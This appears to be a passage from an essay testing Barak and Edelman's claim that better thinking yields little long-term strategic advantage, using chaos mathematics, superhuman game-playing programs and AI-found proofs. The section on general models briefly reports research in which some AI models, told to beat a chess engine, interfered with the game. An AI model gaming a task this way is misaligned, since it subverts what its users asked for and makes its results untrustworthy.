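Barak and Edelman argue that better thinking would bring only small benefits in long-term strategy. The further ahead anyone tries to predict, the more uncertainty remains that no amount of skill can remove, until a sophisticated forecast does no better than a rule of thumb. They call large real-life systems "chaotic" without meaning the term strictly, but the mathematics of chaos shows how returns can diminish. In a chaotic system, small errors double at roughly regular intervals τ. If the initial measurements are off by ε₀, and a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

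$$T=\tau\log_2\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

If errors double every two days and the initial error is a hundredth of Δ, the forecast is useful for about 13 days. Measurements a thousand times more precise would extend that to only about 33 days.

Barak and Edelman also look at which people become leaders. They reason that if processing information quickly were the key to running a company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scores on a Swedish army test. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored on average about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors scored about 1.2 above it, though the chief executives earned three times as much. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the average score of chief executives rises with the size of the company, from about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean in the smallest group,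 so the test seems to measure something that matters. We can also infer little from differences among people about an agent far outside the human range.

Barak and Edelman contrast an AI adviser with an AI chief executive. The adviser recommends a decision and explains how it would improve something the managers can measure, such as market share. The chief executive follows a long-term plan that has no short explanation, much as the only full justification for a queen sacrifice may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. A board of directors would have to trust the AI blindly, which Barak and Edelman think unlikely. People have come to trust Stockfish in this way because of its results over a huge number of games, but a ten-year business strategy produces only one result per decade.

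An agent doesn't have to predict the next ten years to reach a goal ten years away, though. It can act, see what happens and correct its course. Some chaotic systems are easier to control than to predict, because small corrections have large effects. A smarter agent could gain a little from each correction. In a related objection, a reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argues that its title implies no long-term strategy would give an AI a significant advantage, when the AI would need to find only one.

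Barak and Edelman consider the relevant contest to be between an AI with long-term goals and people helped by AI systems with short-term ones. They think the people could hold their own. Chess is a discouraging precedent, as one of their own footnotes shows. Teams of people and engines used to beat engines playing alone, but no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero's release, presumably because the people no longer added anything. However, Barak and Edelman count winning a chess game as a short-term goal, so they could reply that people would remain useful in a contest that lasts for years.

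### Games with hidden information

Games that lack some of the conveniences of chess let us test these arguments. In poker, players can't see each other's cards. Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. It won about five big blinds per hundred hands over 10,000 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets.

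Stratego hides far more information than Texas hold'em, where a player has one of 1,326 possible hands. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways and tries to capture the enemy's flag. *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned the game from scratch. It reached third place on the online platform Gravon, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), former world champion Vincent de Boer says that before DeepNash he had never seen a program come close to beating an experienced player.

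*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, the first superhuman Stratego program, which cost only a few thousand dollars to train. The paper also explains why hidden information makes decisions harder. In chess, a player should choose the move that leads to the best position, but in Stratego the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done with different pieces. Advancing a weak piece as though it were strong works only if the player also advances strong pieces often enough to make the threat believable. Good players therefore must make some choices at random.

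Ataraxos, which plays Stratego, has a network that estimates the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it uses this network to generate possible arrangements, plays out its candidate moves against them, and raises the probability of choosing those that do well. Sokota and colleagues tested it in 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, whom they describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. The games took three weeks, which gave Niemeijer time to look for weaknesses, but Ataraxos could not adapt to him.

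*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, a program that plays Fog of War chess, in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Obscuro keeps a list of all the positions consistent with its observations, usually up to a million, and analyses a random sample of a few hundred. It evaluates the positions it reaches with Stockfish 14, an engine for ordinary chess. Stockfish's evaluations remained useful in a game with hidden information once Zhang and Sandholm combined them with reasoning about what each player knows.

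Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system for seven days on four graphics processors to play a strategy game in which players also act in real time. The table shows how these systems did against the best human players, counting a draw as half a point.

| Game | System | Human opponent | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
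| Stratego | Ataraxos | Niemeijer | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws | 85% |
| Fog of War chess | Obscuro | Top-ranked player | 16 wins, 4 losses | 80% |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' agent | One of the two strongest players | 189 wins, 67 losses | 74% |
| Generals.io | Straka and colleagues' agent | The other | 32 wins, 18 losses | 64% |

By the Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 99 per cent against Carlsen. The systems with lower scores in the table aren't necessarily less far ahead of people. Sokota and colleagues note that competent players beat top players more often in Stratego than in chess, because strong play in Stratego requires so much randomness. To that extent the results agree with Barak and Edelman, since uncertainty makes a better player less likely to win a single contest. But a small advantage adds up over many contests. If a player has a 64 per cent chance of winning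 each game, independently of the others, the chance of winning most of 101 games is above 99 per cent. A smarter agent might therefore dominate in a business that involves thousands of small decisions and still lose a single war.

These systems still rely on exact rules, clear results and huge amounts of simulated practice. The Stratego simulator runs millions of moves a second. Sokota and colleagues expect their approach to work for other problems if people can build "fast, accurate simulators" for them.

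In Diplomacy, seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate privately in ordinary language before they all move at once, and nobody can win without allies. Meta's Cicero played 40 games online in 2022. Its average score was more than double that of the people it played, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who had played more than one game. These results show that it was a strong player, but not that it was better than the best people. Cicero had a goal with an exact score, as a chess engine does, but it had to pursue that goal partly by persuading people, which chess and Go programs don't have to do.

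Premise 4 therefore holds for only some lessons. Stratego and Diplomacy programs, like chess engines, pursue things that will be useful later and may give something up to get them. We can reasonably expect the same of a more general agent with a fixed goal. But we can't learn from chess how often such an agent would win or how large a disadvantage it could overcome, because those depend on what it knows and what it starts with.

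### General models and mathematical proofs

General AI models can write, program and do mathematics, so they are closer than any engine to the agent that premise 4 describes. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some of them, when told to beat a chess engine, interfered with the game instead. But general models are worse examples than engines of an agent with a fixed goal, because they take on a new task with each instruction.

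The mathematical proofs AI systems found in 2026 may be better examples of superior thinking than Go moves. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. According to Radar Digital, a team of agents found the proof using an internal version of the general model Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

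AlphaGo gave no reasons for move 37, so professionals had to work out why it was good. A proof consists of reasons, so mathematicians can check each step and try to use the ideas on other problems, which would meet the third degree of understanding. They have already started to work with some of these ideas. For example, OpenAI published a faster way to multiply very large matrices in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved the result, as Andreas Maier wrote in November.

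Some of the proofs also involve invention, and a game's fixed list of legal moves leaves no room for that. OpenAI's models proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reports in his post *The Mathocalypse* that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

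In other ways, proving theorems resembles a game. The rules of logic are exact, nothing relevant is hidden, and a program such as Lean can check whether a proof is correct. A finished proof also leaves out the search that produced it, so it shows why the theorem is true but may not show why the agents tried one construction and gave up on others. People can check a very long proof without understanding it as a whole.

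The speed of the Navier–Stokes solution complicates Barak and Edelman's distinction between short-term and long-term goals. Mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades, but the agents solved it in less than four days. When progress depends only on thought, machines can quickly finish a project that would take people a long time. This speed doesn't help when an agent has to wait for physical results, as in a trial of an anti-ageing drug.

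For mathematicians, these proofs probably show what superior reasoning is like better than Go does, because a general system produced at least some of them and specialists can study them line by line. Most other people will learn more from a game, because they can follow AlphaZero's bishop move if they know the rules of chess, while they would need years of training to follow the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.
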